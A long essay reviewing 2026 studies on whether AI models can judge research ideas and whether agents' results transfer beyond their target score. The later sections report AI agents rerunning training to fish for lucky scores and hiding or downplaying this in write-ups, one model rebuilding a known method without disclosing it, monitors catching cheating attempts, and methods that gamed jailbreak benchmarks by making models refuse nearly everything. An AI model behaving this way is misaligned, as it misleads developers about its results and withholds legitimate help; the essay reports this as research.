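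The models also faced a stricter rule than the experts did. Each model judged every pair twice, with the ideas in opposite orders, and an inconsistent answer counted as wrong, so a model that guessed independently each time would score 25%. Without the extra training, GPT-4.1 scored about 51%, which Wen and colleagues treat as no better than guessing, though it may have been slightly better.

Wen and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to predict which ideas win. Training it on its own written reasoning did not work. Its accuracy was 48.0%, even though they used only examples that had led to correct answers. The version trained only on outcomes reached 77%, but it gave no reasons for its predictions, so nobody could learn from it why some ideas win.

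The pairs came from published papers, which also raises some doubt about what the model learned. Authors usually publish a new method when it beats the baselines, so a model could score well by recognizing which idea is the paper's own. Wen and colleagues checked for this and found similar accuracy whether the newer or the older idea had won. They also tested 289 other possible shortcuts suggested by a language model, such as preferring the more specialized idea. On average, accuracy was 81.3% on pairs where the shortcut pointed to the winner and 68.5% on the others. The model therefore seems to have relied partly, but not entirely, on shortcuts.

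A published result can also be wrong. If researchers tuned their own method more carefully than the baseline, the recorded winner may be the worse idea. An expert who correctly judged the baseline to be better would lose a point, while a model trained on thousands of similar papers could learn to predict the bias.

The choice of pairs probably made the task harder for people as well. Ideas that failed completely rarely appear in papers, so the experts had to choose between two ideas that were good enough to publish or to serve as a comparison. A researcher might do badly at this and still be good at dismissing hopeless ideas, which saves more time in practice.

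Wen and colleagues avoided part of this problem by testing the model on 33 comparisons from an unpublished project. Researchers had spent an average of 103 hours implementing each new idea, whatever the outcome. The model predicted 63.6% of these results correctly, but with so few pairs the 95% confidence interval is about 47% to 80%. Each comparison was between a new idea and its baseline, so always picking the same side could also have scored well if that side usually won.

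We can't tell from the study whether benchmark chasing harmed the experts' judgment, because it had no comparison group of researchers trained in another way. It also tested a skill that the experts rarely practice. Benchmarks give researchers quick feedback on their own changes to one program, but few researchers write down a forecast about another team's method and then check it.

### How a field learns without good judges

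A field can find good methods by trying many and dropping those that fail, even if none of its members can predict which ones will work. Suppose that researchers publish 1,000 changes to a network and only 100 of them help. Other teams then try each change on their own problems, and 80% of the useful changes pass a trial, along with 5% of the useless ones. After one trial, 80 useful and 45 useless changes remain. After a second, independent trial, 64 useful changes and about two useless ones remain, so 97% of the survivors work.

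Something like this happened with the Transformer. SwiGLU, one of the small changes of formula, and RMSNorm, a simpler way of rescaling signals, were among the changes that did well in Narang and colleagues' tests. By the time Zhao and colleagues ran their experiments, both were standard in Llama and other open models, so they were part of the baseline. Most of the changes that failed those earlier tests never caught on. Narang and colleagues' study may have influenced some of these choices, but engineers who train expensive models have their own reasons to drop a change that doesn't help.

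This filter works only if the trials are independent. When later researchers copy the same badly tuned baseline, as they did in metric learning, a useless change can beat it in every trial. Retesting a method on the same benchmark has a similar weakness, and the eye-disease and cassava results suggest that it let through many improvements of little practical use.

Engineers adopt a method if it works for them, but this doesn't filter researchers, whom universities mostly hire for their publications. In Smaldino and McElreath's simulation, selection for publications ruined the labs' methods. Both kinds of selection can happen at once in a real field, so its standard tools may keep improving while the average new paper gets less reliable.

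Individual researchers surely learned some things from the competition, such as how to get a network to train and find bugs, but the evidence is mostly that their programs worked. There is hardly any direct evidence on whether they became better at choosing problems or designing experiments.

### No field without benchmarks

Benchmarks may not explain all of the field's progress. *Data Science at the Singularity* (Donoho, 2023) attributes the speed of recent progress to a combination of shared data, shared code and competitive challenges. Computer chips also became much faster over the same decades, and companies spent far more on research. Lipton and Steinhardt's complaint about papers applies here too, because several things changed together and nobody can remove one to measure its effect.

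Speech recognition comes closest to a natural experiment, since American research went from an era without shared tests to one with them. But the shared tests arrived when government funding returned, and computers had improved in the meantime. The ImageNot experiment also leaves open what would have happened without benchmarks. It suggests that the same networks would have won on a different benchmark, but without any benchmarks, researchers might have found those networks later, found better ones, or spent years arguing about which results to believe.

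It would be easier to study what individuals learn. Researchers could write down predictions before their experiments, and someone could compare the predictions from labs that prize records with those from labs that prize explanations. The comparison would still be imperfect, because the two kinds of lab would attract different students. A developer can avoid this problem with AI models by training two copies of the same model on different rewards and then giving both the same test.

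## Whether AI models can judge an experiment before it is run

To compare the research judgment of two differently trained models, researchers need a way to measure it. Predicting which ideas will work is one part of that judgment, and it is useful in itself because nobody has to test a bad idea that a model can rule out. Several tests from September and October 2026 measure the judgment of recent models, and some researchers have tried to train models directly for better judgment.

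### Predicting 269 results

In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) started with a working program for each of eight MLE-bench contests. Three models each proposed four changes to each program, then two further changes to each of the four modified programs, and wrote and ran the code. The researchers asked for half of the changes to raise the score and half to lower it, without sabotage, so that there would be plausible failures to predict. Of the 288 changes, 269 gave usable data.

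The researchers then gave five models the contest, the current program and its score, the idea, and its code, and asked them to predict the new score. The contests use different metrics, so the researchers divided every change in score by σ, the standard deviation of the changes in that contest. They measured accuracy mainly by R², which is 1 if predictions and outcomes lie on a straight line and 0 if they have no linear relationship.

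| Model | R² | Correct direction | Calculated share of the best idea's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 82% | 70% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 78% | 64% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 76% | 62% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 72% | 42% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 69% | 36% |

Opus 5.5's predictions explained about half of the variance in the results. Its R² was 0.94 in a contest on detecting toxic comments but only 0.39 in one on identifying dog breeds. In the dog-breed contest, GPT-6 Astra had suggested a much stronger penalty on large weights, which it expected to lower the score. Opus predicted a loss of 1.29σ, but the score rose by 1.00σ. Models also misjudged their own ideas. Kimi K3's attempts to improve a program succeeded 52% of the time, compared with 88% for Fable 5.1.

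All five models underestimated large effects. For a real improvement of 2σ, Opus predicted about 1.2σ on average. Even a forecaster whose predictions are right on average will underestimate the largest results, because they usually depend partly on causes that nobody could have foreseen. The slope of such a forecaster's predictions against the outcomes equals its R², so with Opus's R² of 0.49 the slope would be 0.49. Opus's slope was 0.61. When Opus predicted a change of 1σ, the real change averaged about 0.49 / 0.61, or 0.8σ, so its predictions were if anything slightly too large.

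### What a good ranking is worth

An agent that has to choose one idea from many needs a good ranking more than exact predictions. Suppose that predictions and outcomes both follow normal distributions. The correlation between them, r, is the square root of R², which is 0.70 for Opus. The best of 20 ideas will be about 1.87σ better than the average idea, by the same formula that gives the lead of the best of 20 training runs. The idea with the highest prediction stands out by just as much among the predictions, but only a fraction r of that lead carries over to the result:

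E[result of the top-ranked idea] − average = r × cₙ × σ = 0.70 × 1.87σ ≈ 1.31σ

An agent that ran only the idea Opus rated highest would therefore get about 70% of the gain it would get by running all 20 ideas and keeping the best. The number of ideas cancels out, so the share is the same for 5 ideas or 500.

This figure is a calculation, and Bansal and colleagues did not test it by having an agent choose ideas. It may be too low, because they ran each idea only once. The best measured result is therefore partly luck, which no model could predict and which wouldn't last if the idea were run again. On the other hand, the figure may be too high, because the deliberately bad ideas widened the range of outcomes. Ideas that are all meant to help would probably be harder for an agent to rank.

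The result of an idea depended little on which model wrote the code. Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3 each implemented the same 66 ideas, and for 58 of them the two results were within 0.25σ of each other. But all eight tasks were small, and the researchers stopped any run that took more than 15 minutes.

### Forks in agents' own runs

In longer projects, the effect of a decision may not show until much later. In *The Tasteful Agent*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark, TASTE-BENCH, from 502 such decisions in agents' recorded work, 390 from software engineering and 112 from machine learning research. Each question gives a model the task, the work up to the decision, and two possible next steps.

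The researchers found some forks where two attempts at the same task had taken different directions and one had turned out better. They found others where a single agent had failed with one approach and then succeeded with another.

In one question, an agent has to repair a language model with damaged embeddings, the vectors that represent words. The agent has noticed that the vectors are unusually short. It can either rescale them all or train only the vectors. The attempt that trained the vectors ended with a lower loss (7.38) than the attempt that rescaled them (10.15), even though rescaling looks like the natural fix.

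As in Wen and colleagues' test, a model gets a question right only if it chooses correctly with the options in both orders, so guessing would score 25%. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 59.7%, with the engineering and research questions each counting for half. When each answer is counted separately, 65.2% of its answers were right, compared with 50% for guessing.

Another model sorted the questions by when the deciding evidence appeared. The accuracies are averages over all 14 models tested.

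| When the evidence appears | Questions | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A decisive fact is visible before the fork | 158 | 62.3% |
| Hints before the fork are enough | 219 | 42.9% |
| The next step shows it | 56 | 31.5% |
| Only further work shows it | 69 | 21.0% |

More reasoning did not help. Raising the reasoning setting from lowest to highest changed GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy by −0.2 points and GPT-5.6 Luna's by +2.2 points, both within the noise. In Bansal and colleagues' test, however, more reasoning raised Opus 5.5's R² from 0.35 to 0.49. This may be because Opus could work through the complete code of a proposed change, whereas at many forks the facts the models needed did not exist yet.

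The overall scores probably understate how well models choose in ordinary work. Pan and colleagues discarded questions that four other models could all answer from the wording of the options alone. In one group of questions, this and other filtering lowered those models' accuracy from 76%–86% to 35%–64%. The benchmark therefore overrepresents decisions where the better option doesn't look better. Two thirds of the questions also come from moments when an agent chose wrongly.

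Pan and colleagues report no accuracy for people who chose before seeing the outcome. An experienced researcher might do no better than the models when the evidence is far in the future.

### Experts and models with the same budget

A researcher also has to come up with the options. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this with eight unpublished research tasks, such as choosing data for training a language model. The researcher, who can be a person or a model, describes an experiment in words. A separate agent, always based on Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it and reports the results without interpreting them. The researcher then plans the next experiment. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours on one GPU.

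The researcher sees scores on validation data, but the final result comes from a hidden test set. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, at least two per task, and used the best human attempt on each task as the standard. They measured judgment as a compute multiplier:

compute multiplier = GPU hours the expert needed / GPU hours the model needed

A model's multiplier compares how long the expert and the model took to reach the same score. If the expert used all 40 hours to reach a score that the model reached in 20, the multiplier is 2.

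Over six attempts per task, Opus 5.5 averaged a multiplier of 2.30, meaning it needed less than half as much computing time as the best expert. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, because there were only eight tasks and the multipliers often differed greatly between them. Fable 5.1 averaged 1.72, but its interval runs from 0.75 to 3.70, so it may have been worse than the experts. Jaffe and Sherburn compared the newest models with Opus 5.0 and then converted the results to the human scale.

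The lead in final scores was smaller. On a scale where a deliberately weak solution gets 0 and the best expert gets 1, Opus 5.5 averaged 1.14. Scores improve slowly late in an attempt, so a small lead can represent many hours of computing. An attempt by Opus cost $282 on average, including the chip, while an expert's cost $9,123, mostly salary.

The experts were still better at telling real gains from luck. The strongest of them began by measuring how much scores varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a new seed. People also usually changed one thing per experiment, while Fable tended to combine several training runs in one experiment.

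Thinking longer between experiments may help. When the scaffold made Opus 5.0 write up to 200,000 tokens before it could wait for a result, its multiplier was 1.38 times as high, though the interval (0.86 to 2.18) is also consistent with no improvement. The model often wrote down numerical predictions and conditions for stopping an experiment early, which few human researchers do.

Jaffe and Sherburn also asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from these attempts. To estimate the limit on how accurate a prediction could be, they repeated 24 experiments nine times each with new seeds. The best models' accuracy was about halfway between that of repeating the last score and this limit. The true limit is probably lower, because the estimate leaves out differences in how the coding agent might implement an idea.

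### Taste or optimization?

Jaffe and Sherburn define research taste as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results. In *TasteVal*, however, they chose the problem and the metric themselves, and feedback came quickly. A skeptic could therefore object that the compute multiplier measures how efficiently someone raises a given metric. A researcher would get no credit for noticing that the metric wasn't worth raising.

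They concede much of this. They call what they measure "experimental" taste, say it does not include picking problems, and attribute recent progress mainly to "increasing ability to perform shallow and moderate optimization". Another model sorted 540 of the models' final submissions by originality. Most either tuned a known recipe or combined published methods. Some changed a published method, but none contained a component new to the literature.

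The human experts' submissions contained no new components either. Tuned recipes made up 20% of the submissions, combinations 72%, and changes to a published method 8%. Forty hours on one chip may not be enough for inventing a new component to be worthwhile. The comparison with people is therefore fair for this task, but it covers the kind of work that models are likely to be best at.

The best reply to the objection is an experiment in which Jaffe and Sherburn hid the metric on four of the tasks. The researcher got no validation data and knew only that a hidden score existed. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither drop was statistically significant. The experts had seen the metric, so the hidden-metric figures are lower bounds on the models' multipliers relative to people who hadn't.

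Both models responded by building their own tests. Opus 4.5 mostly tested on a set-aside part of its training data, and the results often predicted the hidden score badly. Opus 5.0 often looked for public datasets that resembled the hidden data it expected. Working out how to measure progress is part of research judgment, and Opus 5.0 seems to have been better at it. But both models were still guessing at a goal someone else had set. *TasteVal* supports a claim about experiments once the goal is fixed, which is narrower than the word "taste" suggests.

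### Learning from a teacher that knows the answer

These tests can't show why newer models do better. Researchers who train judgment directly can compare a model before and after.

Pan and colleagues did this with Qwen3.6-27B, an open model, as both teacher and student. The teacher's prompt contained the right answer to a TASTE-BENCH question, so the teacher's written reasoning almost always reached that answer. The student's prompt did not contain the answer. Training adjusted the student's weights so that the student gave each word of the teacher's reasoning about the same probability as the teacher did.

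The researchers used only the software engineering questions and tested each student on tasks it had not trained on. Accuracy on those tasks rose from 30.0% to 47.9%, compared with 56.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol. When measured on single answers, accuracy improved by 44 points on the training questions but only about 20 on the new ones, so less than half the improvement transferred. The teacher also wrote its reasons to fit a known answer, much as researchers explain a result after seeing it, and such reasons can be convincing but wrong.

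They then had the student advise another agent on 41 software tasks. The agent solved 14.6% of them without advice, 33.7% with the student's advice, and 39.0% with advice that was always correct. The advice came in notes describing choices that other agents had faced in earlier attempts at the same tasks, with one option to take and one to avoid. The notes also included an instruction to run tests before submitting.

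An agent with a new task would have no such notes. Even poor advice might help by pointing out the difficult decisions, and the reminder to run tests could help by itself. A comparison with advice from the untrained model would have measured the value of the training, but Pan and colleagues did not try it. On the full set of engineering questions, when the answers from both orders of the options were combined into one decision, the untrained model chose the better option 53% of the time and the student 74%.

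The labels are also based on scores, since the better direction is the one whose attempt passed the tests or did better on the task's metric. They avoid one distortion of published work, because the records include failed attempts that nobody would have published. But an attempt can succeed or fail for reasons unrelated to the fork, and most branches ran only once. Pan and colleagues had models check each label against the full record. Separately, two people who had seen the outcomes each reviewed 100 questions. They agreed with the label in 170 of the 172 judgments where they had a clear preference. In the other 28, they thought that neither option was better or that the choice didn't explain the result.

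An agent that games its score could also produce a false label. The research questions, which were not used in training, came from a METR collection of agent behavior that threatens the integrity of evaluations. The model that wrote the questions had instructions to reject scores that an agent had only claimed, but it might miss a subtler shortcut.

### Forecasters trained on leaderboards

Published leaderboards offer far more training data. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, May 2026) draws 11,488 pairs of ideas from Papers with Code, a now-closed website that gathered benchmark results. Both ideas in a pair come from the same leaderboard, and the label marks which one scored higher. The descriptions omit names, dates and results.

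They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to name the winner. Its accuracy rose from 20.1% to 77.1%, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5. Guessing would again give 25%. The test ideas were new to the model, but many came from the same leaderboards as the training ideas. On leaderboards outside language research, the trained model scored 45.7% and GPT-5 scored 46.0%, so much of the trained model's advantage probably came from training on what tends to win on language benchmarks. Some of the skill did transfer, since a related version scored 67.5% on Wen and colleagues' test pairs.

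Mule and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train the model to explain its choices, with a reward that depended mainly on the final answer. One version gave shorter and shorter reasons, and sometimes preferred an idea because it was "more recent" even though neither description had a date. Newer methods usually score higher on a leaderboard, so a model that can guess which idea is newer will often be rewarded for it.

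These labels are published scores, so the forecaster could learn to predict the effects of uneven tuning, as Wen and colleagues' model could. Before 2020, a forecaster trained on metric learning results would have learned to predict that the contrastive loss scores far below newer methods, and it would have scored well on test pairs from the same papers.

A developer who used this forecaster to choose experiments or to reward another model could pass these errors on. Mule and colleagues suggest both uses but have not yet shown how well it works for choosing among an agent's ideas.

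### Citations as a measure of taste

Benchmark scores say little about whether a problem was worth solving. In March 2026, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, tried to include this by defining taste as the ability to judge and propose ideas with high potential impact. They measure a paper's impact by the citations it can expect over time:

I(p) = Σₜ E[cₜ(p)]

Here cₜ(p) is the number of new citations that paper p receives in year t. In practice, they used the citations that papers had already received. They built 720,341 pairs of papers from the same field and year, with one paper in each pair cited much more than the other. They then used reinforcement learning to train models to pick the more cited paper.

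The best of the trained models, with 30 billion weights, improved from 69.7% to 82.7%. GPT-5.4 scored 81.6% without this training, so the method mainly brought a smaller model up to the level of a much stronger one. The trained model did about as well (83.1%) on papers from 2025, after the training period.

The model's input is each paper's title, abstract and date. Abstracts often report results, so this does not test whether the model can judge an experiment before it is run. In one example, the model correctly favored a paper on training algorithms, partly because it predicted that the topic would stay relevant longer than the rival paper's. A topic's staying power helps predict citations, but it reflects popularity more than the quality of the work.

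Citations are another score, and they can reward the faults that inflate benchmark results. Researchers have to cite the record they are trying to beat, even if it came from a lucky run or a weak baseline. A paper with a false explanation can also collect thousands of citations because its method works. Mahajan and colleagues (2025), who had built an earlier test from how quickly papers gain citations, called it "a flawed metric" in *TastyBench*.

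Tong and colleagues then used their citation model as a grader. A second model proposed several follow-up ideas for a paper, the grader compared every pair, and each idea's reward was the share of comparisons it won. After training, the model's ideas beat those of the untrained version more often than not. This shows that the ideas looked more promising to evaluators, but not that anyone would cite the resulting papers or that the experiments would work.

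### Labels that don't come from publications

Anthropic's TASTE benchmark (unrelated to TASTE-BENCH) takes its labels from people instead. It contains 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals, and the right answer for each pair is the proposal that experienced researchers preferred. Anthropic estimates that other researchers would agree with these labels 77% of the time. Researchers' preferences can reflect whether a question is worth asking, which a benchmark score doesn't measure. But a model trained on them would also learn the researchers' mistakes, and the experts in Wen and colleagues' study did no better than chance at predicting which ideas had performed better.

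Another option is to run new experiments and keep every result. Bansal and colleagues' dataset is a small example. Every idea starts from a program whose score the researchers know, and the failures stay in the data. Nobody needed one idea to look better than another in order to publish a paper. Since each run lasted at most 15 minutes, repeating all 288 ideas ten times would take at most 720 hours of computing and would make the labels depend much less on luck.

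Such labels would still favor ideas that produce results quickly. A model trained on them would learn what raises a score within 15 minutes, and an idea that needs a week of further work would count as a failure.

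## Whether agents' results hold up beyond the score they worked for

An agent can be good at predicting which changes will raise a score and still produce methods that improve only that score. To check for this, someone has to test the agent's finished work on something it could not see. Three studies from 2026 did this with agents that worked for days at a time. The results held up well in one study and badly in the other two.

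### Ten failures with public benchmarks

An alignment failure is a way a model's behavior departs from what its developers want. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner assigned agents to fix ten of these, one at a time. The ten included deception, sycophancy and prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in a document it is only supposed to read. The work was done in an Anthropic fellowship program, and the agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. For each failure, the researchers picked a small open model, with two to seven billion weights and plenty of room to improve.

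Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours, repeating these steps:

1. The agent reads a survey of earlier research and a leaderboard of the team's results, then chooses a method and describes it in a short paper.
2. A monitor, also running on Opus 4.8, reads the code. It rejects any method that uses benchmark data or imitates a stronger model.
3. The agent trains the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip.
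4. A separate program scores the trained model on three to five public benchmarks and posts the result.

On each benchmark, the score is the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

closed = (score after training − score before) / (1 − score before)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which penalizes uneven results. A method that closes 80%, 80% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks averages 57%, but its geometric mean is 40%. According to Anthropic, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure.

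### How far the checks were from the score

The agents knew which benchmarks made up their score but never saw the questions. For each failure, Chen and colleagues also held back one benchmark that did not count toward the score. The top method on the leaderboard beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark for all ten failures.

Some held-out benchmarks were similar to the scored ones. For power seeking, the researchers used new games from a benchmark the agents were already working on. The held-out test for prompt injection differed more, because the model had to resist hidden instructions while using software tools.

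Petri, an auditing program, was a tougher check. One language model invents a situation, talks to the model under test for up to five turns and then grades that model's worst behavior, a format none of the benchmarks use. Models trained with the agents' methods did better than the untrained model on almost every combination of failure and conversation length. The methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. But Petri tested for the same ten failures, so it can't show whether the models became safer in other ways.

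For two of the failures, Chen and colleagues audited methods from different parts of the leaderboard. Petri's scores run from 1 to 10, and lower is safer:

| Method's place on the leaderboard | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Nearly all the benefit came from reaching the middle of the leaderboard. Above that, agents kept raising the benchmark score with little effect on the audit score. ImageNet records after 2014 had a similarly small effect on results for medical and farm images. The audit score might still be improving, but too slowly for this test to detect with only four methods per failure.

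### When the agents had only one benchmark

Chen and colleagues also ran the agents with a single benchmark as their score. On prompt injection, the winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. When tested on two benchmarks the agents had not worked on, it made the model worse on one, widening the gap by 11.9%, and closed 2.0% of the gap on the other.

They repeated this on jailbreaks, prompts designed to get a model to help with something harmful. Three teams of eight agents worked on one benchmark per team. All three teams raised their own score, but on the benchmarks they had not worked on, the average change was close to zero. Some methods succeeded by making the model refuse almost everything. In the worst case, it answered only 6% of harmless requests. A separate check for excessive refusals rejected such methods.

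This is strong evidence that the choice of score determines whether an agent's results transfer, since the agents and the small model were the same as in the main experiment. Using several varied benchmarks made it hard for the agents to raise their score without changing the behavior the benchmarks were all meant to measure, while using only one led to a clear case of benchmark chasing.

Even the broader score did not account for how well models followed instructions. In the main experiment, the researchers rejected methods that clearly damaged general abilities, but their instruction-following test had only 200 prompts and could miss a drop of 11 points. Scores on this test fell for all ten winning methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. Any one of these drops could be noise, but the fact that all ten scores fell suggests that the methods made models worse at following instructions.

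### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues paid 28 experienced safety researchers to propose methods for seven of the failures, with up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven. The agents took 6.4 hours on average to overtake the researchers.

The agents closed an average of 85% of the gap on deception across several runs, compared with an average of 20% for six human proposals. They beat the best human proposal by much less, about 20%.

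The agents saw a score after every attempt and could try again, making about 150 attempts per failure. The researchers submitted a written proposal and never saw its results. On three of the seven failures, no human proposal both passed the check on general abilities and scored above zero. Seeing the results once might have let the researchers fix some of these proposals. The best of 150 noisy scores also overstates the true result on average, as does the best of 20 training runs. Chen and colleagues accept both points and don't treat the comparison as a direct contest between people and agents.

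They also started 30 new runs from the researchers' ideas, and these did no better than runs in which the agents chose their own direction. So the agents' results probably came more from repeated testing than from better first ideas. The agents mostly used known techniques. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, following a published approach.

The researchers' monitors flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods as cheating. In 26 of these, the agent reran the same method to try for a lucky score, which one agent called "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". None of the 39 became a reported method.

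### Commercial models

It is less certain that such methods work on the models that companies sell. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an earlier project in which nine Claude agents looked for ways to train a strong model under the supervision of a weaker one. The agents easily outperformed human researchers, but The Decoder reports that their best method had no effect when Anthropic tried it on its production models.

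Chen and colleagues had more success with an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not received most of its alignment training. Claude Sonnet 5, a weaker model, tried over 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours. The best closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. However, Sonnet's score in this experiment came from Petri, so Petri could no longer serve as an independent check.

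### A training method the agents had not seen

The agents in these experiments could succeed with published techniques. Epoch AI, a research group, tested whether agents could invent a new one. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the test, called InnovationEval. Epoch chose a paper too recent for the models to have seen. The paper introduced Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Each agent had 3,000 hours of GPU time, no internet access and a strong existing training method to beat. Epoch then compared each agent's improvement over that method with SDPO's.

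On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. But the method slowed training, and at equal training times the figure fell to 15%. Even that gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods that Sol had access to. Claude Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

Both agents' write-ups made their results look better than they were. When the agents stopped making progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the luckiest results. Their records show that they knew this would inflate the scores. Fable described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". It mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol didn't mention its own.

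The write-ups also described the new mechanisms in detail but left out that these did very little, and they barely mentioned the older work behind them. Owen and Bye are unsure how much of this was deliberate cheating and how much was confusion. Either way, a developer who relied on the write-ups would have believed in two discoveries that did not exist. Published papers can mislead in the same ways.

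Two newer models had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, so their task was closer to implementing a known idea. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO but did not mention this in its write-up. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several bad results. Owen and Bye also gave Fable 5 the full paper, and it still did not match the original result, so a shortage of ideas was not the agents' only problem.

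This comparison is demanding because Epoch chose SDPO after human researchers had already succeeded with it. Many other teams were presumably trying to improve training at the same time and found nothing as good. A typical group of researchers given the same 3,000 hours might not have invented SDPO either. InnovationEval has used only one paper so far, and the agents might do better on a different problem.

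### Two questions without a score

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested an agent without a target score. For each of two unpublished papers, they asked the researchers who wrote it for its main question. One was how the personalities that language models adopt are structured and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a model for tables of data is receiving data unlike what it was built for. The agent then had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing time to write a paper on each question. The original authors reviewed the agent's papers as they would conference submissions. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation.

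The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, the same model that did well on alignment failures. They handled essentially all of the engineering, including hundreds of experiments and repairs to rented machines. The authors thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and similar to their own, but rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Several of the researchers who ran the study also acknowledge that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively. Still, AI reviewers raised many of the same objections, and the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance.

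### Five ways to fail

Kirgis and colleagues read the agents' records and identified five failures, only some of which look like benchmark chasing.

The agents showed poor judgment about what counts as good research. They dropped promising hypotheses after testing them on small datasets that they had invented or picked by hand. After a few signals failed to detect unfamiliar data, one agent concluded that no signal of that kind could work. Viet Nguyen, the author who reviewed its paper, called this "a huge leap". Benchmark chasers also draw firm conclusions from weak evidence, but they usually claim successes, whereas these agents claimed failures.

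**Uncreative responses to criticism.** When reviews pointed to basic flaws, the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims, which looks a lot like writing for reviewers. They also gave too much weight to the most lenient AI reviewer, much as a researcher might choose the metric that makes their results look best. But if the agents had cared only about their reviews, they would have had good reason to try something bolder after ten rejections.

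Both agents failed to abandon a bad approach. They gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and then made only small adjustments, as in hill climbing. This failure is probably the closest match to benchmark chasing, but people who have never used a leaderboard also cling to failing projects, and the instructions required a paper even if the agent had nothing worth reporting.

The agents used their time and money poorly. Both left more than half of their model budget unspent, and one declared its project finished seven hours early. People chasing a record tend to use up their time and budget.

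One agent planned about 42 hours of exploration and stopped after five. Both papers exceeded the conference's length limit. Kirgis and colleagues attribute these lapses to the difficulty of keeping track of instructions over several days, a difficulty with no obvious connection to scores.

They found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results to make a paper more convincing. Both agents started with more appealing claims and dropped them when the evidence contradicted them. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol had most of the same weaknesses, though Sol used up its $3,000 in just over two days. Sol too recorded its hypotheses in advance and reported a negative result.

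In InnovationEval, the same model, Sol, had sought lucky scores through reruns without disclosing it. One plausible reason for the difference is that InnovationEval gave Sol a score it could raise by rerunning, while an unanswered question did not. The instructions and scaffolds also differed, so this explanation is tentative.

### What separated success from failure

A measurable target helps, but InnovationEval had one too. Fable 5 did very well with a number to improve in Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, which gave 18 models a small language model and asked them to reach a fixed validation loss in as few training steps as possible. The starting program took 3,290 steps and the human record was 2,600. Fable's best run took 2,726, closing 81.7% of the gap. To claim a record, an agent had to train its program with eight fixed seeds and pass on the average, so it could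 not benefit from retrying with new seeds.

None of the 153 runs produced a fundamentally new method. The winning programs combined techniques similar to ones in the literature, and almost every model found the same ideas. Stronger models did better because they retested borderline results, removed changes that had stopped helping, and retried failed ideas after the rest of the program had changed. This resembles the research taste that other tests have measured, and it worked because the agents got a clear result after each run.

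| Work | Task | Score to work from | Could known methods succeed? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Reduce a known alignment failure | Yes | Yes | Gains held up on new tests |
| Prime Intellect | Shorten a training run | Yes | Yes | Best run closed 81.7% of the gap |
| Owen and Bye | Match a new training method | Yes | Apparently not | At most 15% of the gain |
| Kirgis and colleagues | Answer an open research question | No | Unclear | Authors rejected both papers |

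The agents therefore did well when they had a number to improve and could improve it by testing and combining known methods, but badly when the task required a new method or when they had to decide what would count as an answer. The choice of model can't explain the whole pattern, because Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 each did well on one task and badly on another. The amount of computing can't explain it either. About 150 half-hour training runs add up to 75 GPU hours per alignment failure, a fortieth of what each agent had in InnovationEval.

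However, Chen and colleagues measured improvement over small models they had chosen for their bad behavior, while InnovationEval started from a strong baseline. If the safety agents had needed to beat the best published method with equal tuning, they would probably have closed less of the remaining gap. Prime Intellect also started several runs for most models and continued the most promising one, so the 81.7% is a best result. After 24 hours, Fable's best run had closed about 41%.

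### Separating training from the task

None of these studies shows what training on scores does to an agent, because they gave different tasks to finished commercial models whose training is undisclosed. If an agent handles open questions badly, training on scores may have narrowed its judgment. It's also possible that the model never had that judgment, and that training on scores had no effect on it or even improved it.

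To settle the question, researchers could train some copies of a base model by reinforcement learning on scored research tasks, and other copies by the same amount of reinforcement learning on ordinary programming problems. A third group could do the same research tasks but earn rewards only for improvements that held up when rerun on hidden data. Comparing the first and third groups would show whether any harm came from scores in general or from scores that are easy to inflate.

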